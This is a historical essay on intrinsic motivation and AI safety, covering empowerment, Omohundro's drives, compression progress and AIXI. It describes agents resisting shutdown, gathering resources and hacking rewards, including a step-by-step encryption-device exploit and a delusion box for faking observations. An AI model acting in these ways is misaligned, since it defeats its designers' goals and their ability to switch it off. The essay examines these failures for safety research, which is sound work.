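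This gives a robot's teacher indirect control. The teacher can take away the screen and leave the ball, but can't keep the robot working on the ball once the robot's predictions have stopped improving. Oudeyer and colleagues note that a weighted sum can combine learning progress with other rewards, so a designer could add a reward from the teacher, but they did not do this in the Playground Experiment. People affected that experiment only as passers-by, whose movements sometimes set off the robot dog's sensor for swinging objects.

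A curious robot may also seek people out without any reward for pleasing them. In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) put a robot among objects, some of which responded to its sounds. It explored the silent ones first, then became interested in vocal exchanges, although it had no specific drive to communicate.

The 2007 paper tentatively extends the same idea to infants. In their second month, babies repeat movements such as kicking, and the effects of their own bodies are the easiest thing for them to learn to predict. Between two and four months they turn to people, whose responses parents deliberately make regular. After five months they turn to objects and gain "increased control" over them. Oudeyer and colleagues stress that this is speculation and that children have other drives too. A robot that attended to people only for the sake of learning progress would lose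 interest in them once it could predict what they did, and their guidance would then stop influencing it.

"Control" in these passages means control of the environment, including a robot's control of its own body. Singh and colleagues use the word the same way when they describe reinforcement learning as an agent becoming more skilled at controlling its environment.

### Walls, motors and physical safety

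Oudeyer and colleagues warned that a robot drawn to unpredictable events might keep running fast into a wall because it cannot predict exactly how it will bounce, behaviour they called sometimes "dangerous". Rewarding the robot for progress in prediction removes the attraction as long as the bounce stays unpredictable. But if the robot could learn to predict the bounce, it would have a reason to keep crashing until it had done so.

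The dog was safe because it could not walk and a separate program controlled its individual leg motors. The iCub's protective layer limited movement in a more elaborate way.

In *Developmental Robots*, Weng and Zhang gave safety as one reason for having robots develop. They argued that it is extremely hard to program a robot to behave properly in an unfamiliar human environment, and harder still for a humanoid, which needs many sensors to work there "safely and effectively". On this view, a robot that keeps learning is safer because its programmers cannot foresee every situation. The argument is somewhat persuasive for stairs and doorways, but it applies less well to the period when the robot is still learning which movements hurt people.

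### Robot ethics and early AI safety

Robot ethics was becoming its own subject in these years. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio organised the first international symposium on "roboethics" in Sanremo in January 2004. The *Science* article appeared three years too early to respond to the symposium. It lists space exploration and nuclear waste cleanup among the expected benefits and mentions no risks. Singh and colleagues' 2004 paper and the 2007 Sony paper do not discuss ethics either. Researchers from the two fields may still have met at conferences, and papers about algorithms would not necessarily record such meetings.

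On the day *Science* published the article, J. R. Molloy forwarded its summary to the Extropians mailing list in a message headed *ROBOT* (2001). The list was a meeting place for enthusiasts of future technology, including some of the people who would start AI safety research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, was an active member. He could have seen the summary there, but the message doesn't establish that he read it.

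### Barto on badly chosen rewards

The developmental roboticist who wrote most directly about the dangers of reward was Barto. His first step was technical. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a paper he co-wrote, asked what makes a reward function good. They separated the reward that the agent learns from and the measure by which its designer, or evolution, judges the result. The best reward function is then

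r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

Here F is the designer's measure, h is the history of an agent's behaviour as it learns from reward r, and E is the average over the environments it might face. If the designer wants balls in the doorway, F counts the balls there. The best r may well include a bonus for exploring, because the bonus leads the agent to find the ball sooner.

This separation resembles one that alignment researchers rely on, between what an agent optimises and what people want. It defines a bad reward precisely, as one that produces behaviour that scores poorly on F. But it assumes that the designer can write F down and compare rewards across realistic environments. Safety researchers especially doubt that designers can write F down, since people often discover what they left out of a goal only when a machine pursues it.

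In a 2019 essay looking back on his work in reinforcement learning, Barto wrote that an agent's success depends on how well the reward function captures the designer's goal, and that any method based on optimisation can produce unexpected results. He recalled King Midas, whose touch turned his food and his daughter to gold, and "The Monkey's Paw", a story about wishes granted too literally that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had used in 1964 to warn about machines. He also cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI. The playroom paper, which Barto and his colleagues published 40 years after Wiener's warning, does not mention the problem.

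Barto considered this literalness a smaller problem in simulation. He wrote that in the physical world, designers must ensure that an agent does not harm itself or the people around it, either while learning or afterwards. He made an exception only for benign environments such as games, where the worst outcome is tolerable. In his 2010 overview, Schmidhuber had been more willing to assume that the real world is benign too.

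Barto was somewhat reassured that engineers have used optimisation for centuries and that control engineers have long dealt with automatic systems whose failures could be catastrophic. He thought reinforcement learning researchers had an obligation to adapt these engineering practices. His warning applies to rewards in general, not only to curiosity.

Barto returned to the engineering comparison in 2025, when he and Richard Sutton won the Turing Award for their work on reinforcement learning. He criticised companies for releasing software to millions of people without safeguards, and compared it to testing a bridge by having people use it, according to Slashdot's *Turing Award Winners Sound Alarm on Hasty AI Deployment*.

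## 2005–2014: Empowerment, a measure of an agent's control over its world

Rewards for learning fade when an agent has nothing left to learn. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005), Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire proposed a motivation based on how much an agent could change its world, and sense the changes, from its present situation, instead of on learning. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro warned that advanced AI systems with harmless goals would still protect themselves and gather resources. The Hertfordshire group had proposed, as useful, a drive close to those Omohundro considered dangerous.

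### Why an animal might want options

Klyubin and colleagues started from the biological problem that an animal cannot learn which actions are fatal by trying them. Evolution can supply some of the right responses, but deaths provide sparse feedback and populations are often small. They suggested that animals may have a general-purpose way to judge which situations are better, which uses local information and suits any kind of body.

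The researchers looked for a general guide to behavior in what more specific guides have in common. In each of their examples, the better situation is the one with more options. A bacterium surrounded by sugar survives longer and can reach more places. A chimpanzee with high status has a wider choice of mates, and a person with money has more opportunities. Players of the board game Othello improved their strategy when they discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player.

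Salge and colleagues later divided this idea into three hypotheses: that animals without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, that evolution tends to increase it, and that it gives artificial agents a motivation useful for many tasks. They wrote that research on all three was still inconclusive. Most of the simulations show what an empowerment-maximising agent does, which is weak evidence that animals do the same.

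### The definition

The n-step empowerment of an agent in a given situation is

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

- A is a sequence of n actions. In the usual version the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and does not react to anything it senses on the way.
- S′ is what the agent's sensors register after the last action.
- p(a) is the probability of choosing each possible sequence.
- I(A; S′), the mutual information, is the number of bits that the later sensor reading reveals about which sequence the agent carried out. It equals H(S′) − H(S′|A), where H measures uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the reading before anyone knows the actions, and the second is what remains once the actions are known.
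- The maximum means that p(a) takes whatever values make this number largest.

Engineers call this quantity channel capacity and use it to describe how much information a telephone line can carry. Here, the agent's motors are the sender and its sensors are the receiver. Because empowerment is a maximum, it measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

Suppose an agent can set a switch to on or off and then looks at a lamp. If the lamp always matches the switch, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If the lamp does the opposite one time in four, the agent has about 0.19 bits. If the switch has no effect on the lamp, the agent has none.

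Empowerment includes only influence whose effects the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, this ability does not increase the patient's empowerment.

### Counting cells on a grid

The agent is now on an empty five-by-five grid. At each step it can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is, and a move into the outer wall leaves it in place. Its sensors detect which cell it is in. Nothing happens by chance, so the starting cell and the sequence of actions determine where the agent ends up, and H(S′|A) is zero. Empowerment is then log₂ of the number of cells the agent can reach.

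| Steps ahead | Cells reachable from a corner | Empowerment in the corner | Cells reachable from the centre | Empowerment in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 6 | 2.58 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| 4 | 15 | 3.91 bits | 25 | 4.64 bits |
| 8 | 25 | 4.64 bits | 25 | 4.64 bits |

The 25 two-step sequences lead from the centre to only 13 cells, because going north then east ends in the same place as going east then north. An agent in the corner that looks two steps ahead compares the 2.58 bits of its own cell with the 3 bits of the cell next to it, moves to that cell, and continues in this way until it reaches the centre, where it stays.

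With eight steps, the agent can reach every cell from any other, so all cells score the same and it has no reason to go anywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything has no basis for preferring one situation to another. The designer therefore has to choose a horizon and sensors that leave the agent somewhat limited.

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin and colleagues did the same calculation for a ten-by-ten maze. When the agent looked five steps ahead, its empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or about 11 to 46 reachable cells. Cells with high empowerment also tended to be close, on average, to all the other cells in the maze, even though the calculation covered only five steps. This match between local and global structure can fail if something important lies just beyond the horizon.

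They also put a box in the middle of an open grid. When the agent could push the box and see where it was, empowerment was higher near the box, because pushing it created new outcomes the agent could distinguish. When the agent could push the box but not see it, empowerment was the same in every cell. An immovable box lowered empowerment nearby by blocking the agent's way. An agent that follows this measure is therefore drawn to objects it can move, whether or not moving them does any good.

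### What empowered agents did

The best-known demonstration used a simulated pendulum with a motor. Salge and colleagues describe a controller that repeatedly tried several motor settings in a model of the pendulum, calculated the empowerment of each resulting state, and applied the setting that led to the highest value. The controller swung the pendulum up and balanced it upright, although it received no reward for doing so. Empowerment is higher in the upright position because a small push can make the pendulum fall either way, whereas a weak motor has little effect on one that hangs straight down. Jung, Polani and Stone had shown in 2011 that the method also worked for riding a simulated bicycle and for a double pendulum with a motor only at its middle joint.

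Balancing the pendulum is impressive because the controller did not have to learn the value of every position beforehand. But it had an accurate model of the physics, and its behaviour depended on settings that people had chosen. With a stronger motor, the pendulum could stay at the bottom, because the motor had enough force to move it anywhere from there. Salge and colleagues summarise the strong agent's approach as "if in doubt, use a bigger hammer", and concede that most people would have picked upright as the goal anyway. The agent will not seek an outcome the designer wants if that outcome has low empowerment, and nobody then knew how to combine the measure with explicit goals.

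Other simulations applied empowerment to bodies and groups. Klyubin and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find the best sensor layout for an agent at different distances from a signal's source. The search produced sensors that registered position in two dimensions when the agent was close to the source, but only direction when it was far away. In a simulation by Philippe Capdepuy, many agents shared a grid and could sense how crowded each direction was. They formed clusters with gaps, because an agent alone has nothing to sense and an agent in a crowd cannot move.

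### The cost of the calculation

An agent with five actions has 3,125 possible five-step sequences and almost ten million ten-step ones. When outcomes involve chance, counting reachable states is no longer enough, and researchers used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method from communications engineering:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Measure how much the likely outcomes of each sequence differ from the average outcomes of all of them.
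3. Raise the probability of sequences with distinctive outcomes and lower that of the others.
4. Repeat until the estimate of empowerment stops changing.

The controller has to do this for every state it considers entering. Real robots add another difficulty because their joint angles and motor forces vary continuously. Without noise, such a robot could produce infinitely many distinguishable results and its empowerment would be infinite, so designers have to assume some noise and a limit on the motors.

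Jung's group estimated empowerment from random samples, which was too slow to run while a robot was moving. Salge and colleagues made the calculation much faster by treating the effects of actions as approximately linear, but this blurred sudden changes, such as a movable box coming within reach. Their survey found only one test on a physical robot, a basic demonstration in which a Sony robot dog moved its head and sorted situations by what its actions did. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), which studies agents that alter their surroundings to gain options, used only deterministic worlds and sampled only some of the action sequences. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) still describes the standard algorithm as unsuitable for a working robot and proposes a replacement.

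The empowered agents of this period were pendulums and dots on grids, and their calculations covered only a few steps ahead. This limited how much danger anyone could reasonably have seen in the work.

### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro was concerned with much more capable machines. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he listed four drives that self-improving systems would develop: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He presented the argument to AI researchers in Memphis in March 2008, and *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is his transcript of that talk. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games.

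The robot would want to improve itself, because a better search method would help it in every later game. It would also want its improved versions to keep playing chess, so it would state its goal explicitly and protect it from change. It would try to stop anyone from switching it off, because then it could play no more chess. It would try to get more space, time, energy and matter, which help with almost any goal, without caring whom it hurt. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro added that the robot could use money for chess books and tutors, and so would have a motive to rob banks.

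He did not expect simple restrictions to work. A robot denied access to its own code would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. If designers gave it a revulsion against changing itself, it might build a helper without one. But he did not think the drives were unavoidable. He defined them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and recommended giving machines cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws and enforcement.

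No experiment supported Omohundro's argument. It applies only to a system that understands it can be switched off and plans accordingly. An ordinary chess program of 2008 did not meet this condition, because it modelled only the game. Mark Waser disputed the conclusion the same year, arguing that highly intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics. Omohundro's argument is still hard to dismiss for systems that meet its conditions, because it requires no malice and almost no assumptions about the system's goal.

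### Did they know of each other?

The Hertfordshire group's first papers appeared too early to cite Omohundro. He could have cited them, but the 14 references in his 2008 paper cover economics, psychology, evolution and a few works on AI, with nothing on empowerment. Salge and colleagues cite Schmidhuber, Oudeyer and Barto in their survey, but not Omohundro. Either side may have cited the other elsewhere before 2015, but neither did so in these two works, where a citation would have been most useful, which suggests that the groups were working separately.

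Klyubin and colleagues mention that money in the bank is good to have because it gives a person more options. Omohundro also uses money as an example, describing a robot that robs banks for the same reason.

### Keeping options open and acquiring power

Omohundro's robot seeks resources to win at chess, and will spend them whenever that helps. An empowerment maximiser's only goal is to have options, so it would keep a corkscrew but never open a bottle of wine if using up the wine left it with fewer options.

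Empowerment also counts outcomes without weighting them by value. An agent has 4 bits of empowerment in a corridor with 16 doors to identical empty rooms, if it can tell the rooms apart, but only 1 bit in a corridor with two doors, even if one leads to the only charger in the building. An agent that needs the charger has more useful power in the second corridor, at least if its horizon is too short for running out of electricity to affect the calculation. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes this distinction explicit, describing empowerment as "potential influence" and noting that its formula contains no variable for a goal.

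The agent's time horizon and sensors also limit its empowerment. Omohundro expected his systems to explore, even into space, to find resources before others did. An agent that maximises five-step empowerment, by contrast, gives no weight to anything six steps away or to power it cannot perceive. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe the measure as counting options that are "available and visible to the organism".

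An agent can have many options without taking anything from anyone, as it does when alone in the middle of an empty grid. But when agents share an environment, Capdepuy found situations in which one could gain empowerment only by reducing another's. Salge and colleagues report this as a finding about groups and do not ask what would happen if one of the agents were a person. After 2016, safety researchers took up that question and also proved theorems about power-seeking.

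The two ideas are most similar in what they imply about an agent being switched off. Suppose a person is about to switch off an agent standing in a cell of the grid. If the agent stays, its sensors will register the same blank whatever actions it had planned, so it has one possible outcome and an empowerment of log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If it steps out of reach to a cell from which it can move to four others or stay put, it has five possible outcomes and an empowerment of about 2.3 bits. A short-sighted empowerment maximiser would therefore step away, provided its model included the person and the switch. It would do so even if it had no other goal, such as winning a chess game, that being switched off would frustrate.

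## 2009–2012: The dispute over compression progress as a goal for AI

Omohundro's warning covered capable machines with almost any goal. In October 2009, Yudkowsky objected to a specific goal, compression progress, after Schmidhuber presented it at the Singularity Summit in New York. The Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked, hosted the conference. During the questions, Yudkowsky argued that an AI rewarded for compression progress could collect far more reward from a device that encrypts dull data than from doing science or making art.

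### The encryption device

Yudkowsky described the device only briefly. To earn an agent its reward for saving bits, it would have to work roughly like this:

1. The device picks a secret key at random and hides it from the agent.
2. It encrypts a long string of 1s and shows the agent the result. Without the key this looks like random noise, so the agent has to store every bit.
3. It reveals the key. The agent can now replace the stored data with the key and a short note that the message was all 1s.
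4. It picks a new key and starts again.

Suppose each string has a million bits and each key has 128. The agent also needs a decryption program, but it only has to store that once. In each round, the agent then compresses a million bits to little more than 128 and earns a reward of almost a million, though it has only learned another random key. The device has to pick the key because an agent that knew it in advance could compress the data from the start.

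The encrypted string gets around Schmidhuber's solution to the noise trap because it looks like noise when it arrives and becomes compressible when the key appears. The formula then rewards the agent for compressing the string. It doesn't penalize the agent for taking in the noise earlier, because a million incompressible bits add the same length to the output of the old and new compressors.

The device also comes close to the highest score any agent could get. An agent can't save many more bits over its lifetime than its sensors deliver, and with these numbers the device turns more than 99.9% of incoming bits into reward. An astronomer would turn a much smaller share into reward, because some of the data is already predictable and much of the rest is noise that can't be compressed.

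None of Schmidhuber's agents could have built such a device, and Yudkowsky's argument was about more capable ones. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment that Yudkowsky largely wrote, uses the exchange to illustrate a general problem. Let U be the goal that a designer gives the AI, and V what the designer actually values. Among the plans the designer thinks of, π₁ ("do art and science") scores best on U and also does well on V. The AI searches a wider set of plans and finds π₀ ("build the encryption device"), for which

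E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁]

where E[U | π] is the score the AI expects from plan π. By V, π₀ is nearly worthless. Tests may not reveal the problem, since an AI that can't yet build the device will pursue art and science and appear to confirm the designer's expectations. Banning encryption might not help much, because the next-best plan is likely to be a similar trick that the ban doesn't cover.

Schmidhuber usually combined curiosity with external rewards, but that would help only if the designer kept the curiosity reward small. At one point per bit, the device would yield almost a million points a round, which would outweigh any ordinary penalty for neglecting other work.

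### What Schmidhuber claimed in New York

The two detailed accounts of the exchange come from Yudkowsky's side. In *AI Alignment*, the transcript of his 2016 Stanford talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), Yudkowsky jokes that Schmidhuber had found the "one true utility function", the only goal anyone would need to program into an AI. According to Arbital, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the "best and most moral utility function for an AI". Neither account includes Schmidhuber's reply to the objection. The Arbital article's writer appears to have relied on memory, since readers seem to have supplied the year of Schmidhuber's talk and a link to the video in the comments.

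Documents from the time describe Schmidhuber's talk as being about curiosity and art. A press release from the Singularity Institute (2009) announced that he would discuss "the mathematical essence of beauty and creativity", and described another speaker's talk as being about ethics. *Driven by Compression Progress*, the paper behind his talk, says the drive for compression progress already motivates infants, mathematicians, composers and comedians, as well as artificial systems, but does not claim that it would make an AI moral.

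Two people who covered the conference enjoyed the talk. The science blogger Razib Khan, in *Singularity Summit 2009*, called it "probably my favorite presentation" and was still thinking about its treatment of novelty and patterns. A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine often critical of futurism, found it "lively and engaging, if silly". Neither mentions a moral claim or Yudkowsky's question. Khan describes the question periods of some other talks, but he gives most speakers only a few lines, so his omission is weak evidence that the exchange didn't take place.

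It very probably did, as a paper from the following year discusses almost the same objection. Whether Schmidhuber made the moral claim is more doubtful. In 2010 he did recommend building curiosity into artificial general intelligence, and Yudkowsky may have heard a similar recommendation as a claim to have solved the whole problem. Yudkowsky's objection is a problem for the theory even if Schmidhuber never mentioned morality, because it shows that an agent maximising compression progress need not produce art or science.

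### Rayhawk's random numbers

In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010), Moshe Looks, an AI researcher at Google, credits the objection to Steve Rayhawk, who had sent it to him privately in 2009. Rayhawk's version uses a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that expands a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. A seed of n bits produces a sequence of 2ⁿ bits. An agent that doesn't know the seed has to store about 2ⁿ bits. Once it looks up the seed, it needs only about n bits, plus a fixed amount for the generator program. With n = 40, about 1.1 trillion bits shrink to 40 bits plus the program. The designer can make the reward for this compression as large as desired by increasing n, although Looks remarks that most people would find the result very uninteresting.

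Looks then asked whether a perfectly capable agent would fall for this. His answer depends on how the agent measures the resources needed to store its history.

If only the length of the program is measured, computing time doesn't count. Before seeing the seed, the agent can store a short piece from the start of the sequence, about n bits long, with an instruction to try every seed until one reproduces that piece. The program might run for years, but it recreates the whole sequence and is only about n bits long, so learning the seed saves no space.

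The speed prior, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, penalizes the logarithm of a program's running time as well as its length. The search has to test 2ⁿ seeds against about n bits each, which takes roughly n × 2ⁿ steps. Generating the sequence from a known seed takes about 2ⁿ steps. Knowing the seed therefore makes the program about n times faster, which reduces the penalty by only log₂ n bits.

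The third case is an agent that can't run the search at all. The table gives approximate costs, leaving out terms that stay the same.

| How the agent stores the sequence | Cost before the seed | Cost after the seed | Reward when n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any program, with computing time free | n | n | about 0 bits |
| Any program, with the logarithm of running time added | n + log₂ n | n | about 5 bits |
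| Only programs that a limited agent can find and run | 2ⁿ | n | about 1.1 trillion bits |

According to Looks, only the last row matters. Schmidhuber proposed compression progress for agents with limited computing power, and an agent with unlimited power would not need to improve its compressor step by step. Every agent anyone could build is limited, so the objection applies to all of them.

Rayhawk's numbers require an unusual agent, because one that can take in 2ⁿ bits already performs about 2ⁿ steps, and the search takes only about n times as many. A machine that could store a trillion bits could probably also find a 40-bit seed. Yudkowsky's version avoids this problem because the key can be long while the message stays fairly short. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to search, even if the message has only a million bits.

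The speed prior also protects the agent less in Yudkowsky's version. Searching for a 128-bit key takes about 2¹¹⁵ times as many steps as decrypting a million-bit message, so even an ideal agent would earn about 115 bits for each new key. That is a tiny fraction of what a limited agent would earn, but the ideal agent could earn it repeatedly.

### Weighting data by importance

As a remedy, Looks proposed weighting compression progress by the importance of the data. An AI would be rewarded for progress on books or pictures of human faces, but not on a pseudorandom sequence. He thought this was closer to human curiosity, which favours faces and relationships, but conceded that it was less elegant than the original principle. He gave no formula for the weights and did not say who should set them.

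The weights would have to contain much of what people care about, so Schmidhuber's short formula would no longer be enough to specify the goal. An agent might also get around them easily, by using a device that encrypts photographs of faces instead of strings of 1s and then reveals the key. The agent would earn a reward for recovering the photographs because they are the approved kind of data. To prevent this, the designer would have to reward insight into faces but not other ways of storing the pictures in fewer bits, and that distinction is hard to define.

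Looks also raised a criticism about people's impatience. Experiments suggest that people and many animals value a reward r that is t steps away at something more like r/(1 + t) than the rγᵗ of reinforcement learning, which can make them change their minds as rewards get closer. A person who discounts this way values 25 points two days from now at 8.3 and would rather have 10 points today. Ten days earlier, the same person would have preferred to wait for the 25. Looks inferred that someone looking at a complex painting will pursue quick insights even if a slower route would bring more compression progress overall. On his account, the art people like best is paced so that they can't use up the pleasure too soon.

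As this second criticism shows, Looks and Yudkowsky used the same kind of example differently. Looks asked whether compression progress explains human taste. He advised AI designers to keep the theory's limits in mind, but did not describe an AI that fails these tests as dangerous. Yudkowsky took the example as a warning that people are bad at predicting what a powerful AI would do with a simple goal.

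Moshe Looks thanks Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for "helpful discussion", so Schmidhuber almost certainly knew about the objection by 2010, regardless of what he told Yudkowsky in New York.

### Yudkowsky's case against simple goals

A year later Yudkowsky made his general argument in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), published in the proceedings of the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, which Schmidhuber and Looks edited with Kristinn Thórisson. He used "Friendly AI" to mean a self-improving and eventually superintelligent system that leads to a good outcome. He observed that people who first hear of the problem often propose a simple design that they think is sufficient, and that others reply that constraining an AI is undesirable or unnecessary. Yudkowsky argued that the problem can be solved, but not simply. He recommended that an AI learn human values in detail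 and use them as a basis for further reflection.

The argument relies on the claim that human values are complex. The paper cites the philosopher William Frankena's long list of things that people value for their own sake. Arbital's article *Complexity of value* claims that nobody could encode Frankena's list in one page of code, but concedes that this can't be proved without first settling what makes something valuable. If the claim is right, it counts against using compression as the goal. A formula as short as Schmidhuber's would have to leave out most of what people value, for the same reason that a very short program can't reproduce *Hamlet*.

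Yudkowsky didn't reject curiosity itself. In a longer version of the paper, he discussed boredom, which he considered an important part of human values. He argued that an AI that explores only as a means to something else would search until it found the best option and then repeat it, which could make the future worthless. Some readers replied that exploration on the scale of a galaxy would take so long that the AI might never reach the point of repeating itself. Yudkowsky thought people would want an AI to share their taste for variety, but as one value among many.

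The shorter paper cites Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine, his theoretical self-rewriting program, but not his papers on curiosity. Readers of the proceedings would therefore have had no sign that Schmidhuber, one of the editors, had been on the other side of the argument in 2009. His role as editor doesn't mean he agreed with the paper, but it shows that the two men were publishing at the same AI conference, so their disagreement is hard to explain by a lack of contact.

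### Schmidhuber on friendly AI

Schmidhuber gave his views in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview posted in 2011 on LessWrong, a forum founded by Yudkowsky. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity, he answered "Low for the next few months". He thought it quite likely that, within a few decades, an AI would take hours or days to improve itself to vastly superhuman intelligence. His reasons included the Gödel machine and his "creative machines", which set themselves problems and solve them to learn how the world works.

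The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before building artificial general intelligence. Schmidhuber replied that all attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". He argued that once someone publishes a recipe for a self-improving AI that accepts any goal, many users will give their AIs different goals, some of which will conflict with human goals. He expected physics and the supply of resources to determine which AIs multiply, and said of which values are good that "the survivors will define this in hindsight".

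This is an argument about the spread of technology. It implies that friendly AIs would face competition, not that nobody could make one, and it leaves open how a well-meaning designer should choose a goal. The prediction is plausible if many groups can build such systems at about the same time. It is less convincing alongside Schmidhuber's forecast of self-improvement within days, because the first system might then get too far ahead for later ones to compete. One reader of the interview pointed out this tension. Another was shocked that Schmidhuber had not concluded that people should keep such a recipe secret.

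A third reader worried that the interviews could put researchers off the whole subject, because unsolicited emails were followed by criticism from amateurs. Most of the experts the interviewer contacted had not replied. Schmidhuber, who had, said that some of his colleagues were interested in the risks, "but most don't think it's relevant right now".

In 2012 Schmidhuber replied to an essay by the philosopher David Chalmers on machines that improve themselves, pointing out that a Gödel machine keeps its values when it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky accepted this point and, in MIRI's transcript, credits Schmidhuber with pioneering work on it. But keeping a goal is only useful if the goal is right. A Gödel machine whose goal was compression progress, once it found the encryption device, would have no reason to choose science instead.

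Schmidhuber also suggested in the reply that philosophers study possible conflicts between human goals and the tasks that machines set themselves. He thereby acknowledged a risk specific to curious machines, which he had not done in his papers on curiosity up to 2010. However, he did not propose a change to the design of the machines.

### A test the agent cannot choose

The encryption device works because the agent earns reward on data that it has arranged to receive. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, propose scoring progress on a fixed test instead. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people or machines try to maximise it.) Their reward is

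r_t = E(θ_{t−1}) − E(θ_t)

- θ_t is the agent's model after t rounds of learning.
- E(θ) is the model's average prediction error on the test, measured so that a lower error means better compression.
- The test is "sealed", meaning that the agent can't choose its contents, alter it or look at it, beyond receiving whatever scores the designers release.
- The reward is "signed", meaning that the agent loses points when its error rises.

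If the error goes from 5 to 3, up to 4 and then down to 2, the rewards are 2, −1 and 2. They add up to 3, which is the improvement from 5 to 2. The intermediate errors always cancel out, so the agent can't accumulate reward without ending up with a better model. If the designer ignored the negative reward, the total would be 4, and the agent could keep earning reward by forgetting something and learning it again.

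A real test has a limited number of questions, so scores on it are only estimates. Mittal and Gupta proved that the total reward can exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest error in the estimate for any model the agent might become. This limit holds however long the agent runs, because only the first and last scores matter and each can be wrong by at most Δ. They verified the core of the argument with Lean, a program that checks proofs. The guarantee becomes useless if the model is large enough to memorise the test, because Δ is then large. In one experiment, a model trained directly on 24 test items appeared to gain 2.39 points while its performance on new items fell by 1.50.

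Mittal and Gupta also trained a model to transform coloured grids, using 24 kinds of puzzle that it could learn and 8 kinds of pure noise. With their reward, the system that picked the training material chose noise 22% of the time. This is clearly better than the 50% for a reward based on prediction error, but random choice picked noise only 25% of the time, and final accuracy was only slightly higher than with random choice (38.7% against 37.6%). The evidence for scoring on a separate test is stronger, because measured progress was about 40 times larger on material that the agent had selected than on the sealed test.

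They do not discuss Yudkowsky's device, but their result applies to it. Schmidhuber's formula measures progress on the agent's own history, which keeps growing, so the steps don't cancel out and each new encrypted string gives the agent another chance to earn reward. On a sealed test, decrypting the string earns no reward unless it also improves the agent's answers. But the test has to stay sealed, and an agent that can build encryption devices might also be able to tamper with the test or learn its contents.

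The sealed test also makes the agent less open-ended. Its total reward can't exceed the gap between its first score and the best possible one, so it eventually has no reward left to earn. The people who write the test decide which knowledge counts, much as they would by setting Looks's weights. Mittal and Gupta write that their result is "not a safety guarantee" and can't show whether the test covers everything people care about. The test also doesn't restrict how the agent learns, so a robot tested on how vases fall could still earn its reward by dropping one.

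## 2008–2020: Theorists who studied curiosity and safety together

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued that a machine whose only goal was to gain knowledge might be the most suitable kind of artificial general intelligence. Their paper appeared in the same proceedings as Yudkowsky's case against simple goals. Ring worked at IDSIA, the Swiss institute where Schmidhuber had his laboratory. He and Orseau belonged to a small group of theorists who studied exploration together with its dangers, using a theory that Marcus Hutter had developed at IDSIA.

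### AIXI

Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) describes an ideal agent called AIXI, which has unlimited computing power and starts with almost no assumptions about its environment. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and discards those that contradict them. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where l is the program's length in bits, so a 100-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 110-bit one. It then chooses the action with the highest weighted average of future reward across these programs. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but theorists use AIXI to work out what a highly intelligent agent would do before anyone can build one.

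AIXI is designed only to maximize reward. In his 2005 book on the theory, Hutter warned that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by manipulating or threatening their human teachers. Yudkowsky also argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward, according to *Delusion Box*, a LessWrong reference article.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) turned this worry into a thought experiment. Everything the agent observes passes through a device called the delusion box, which the agent can program to change those observations. A robot that is supposed to put a ball in a doorway could instead have the box show it a picture of a ball in a doorway.

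Ring and Orseau compared four agents that resemble AIXI but maximise different things:

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward that arrives with its observations | Sets the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observing that it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
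| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible environments it has ruled out, by weight | Does not keep using it |

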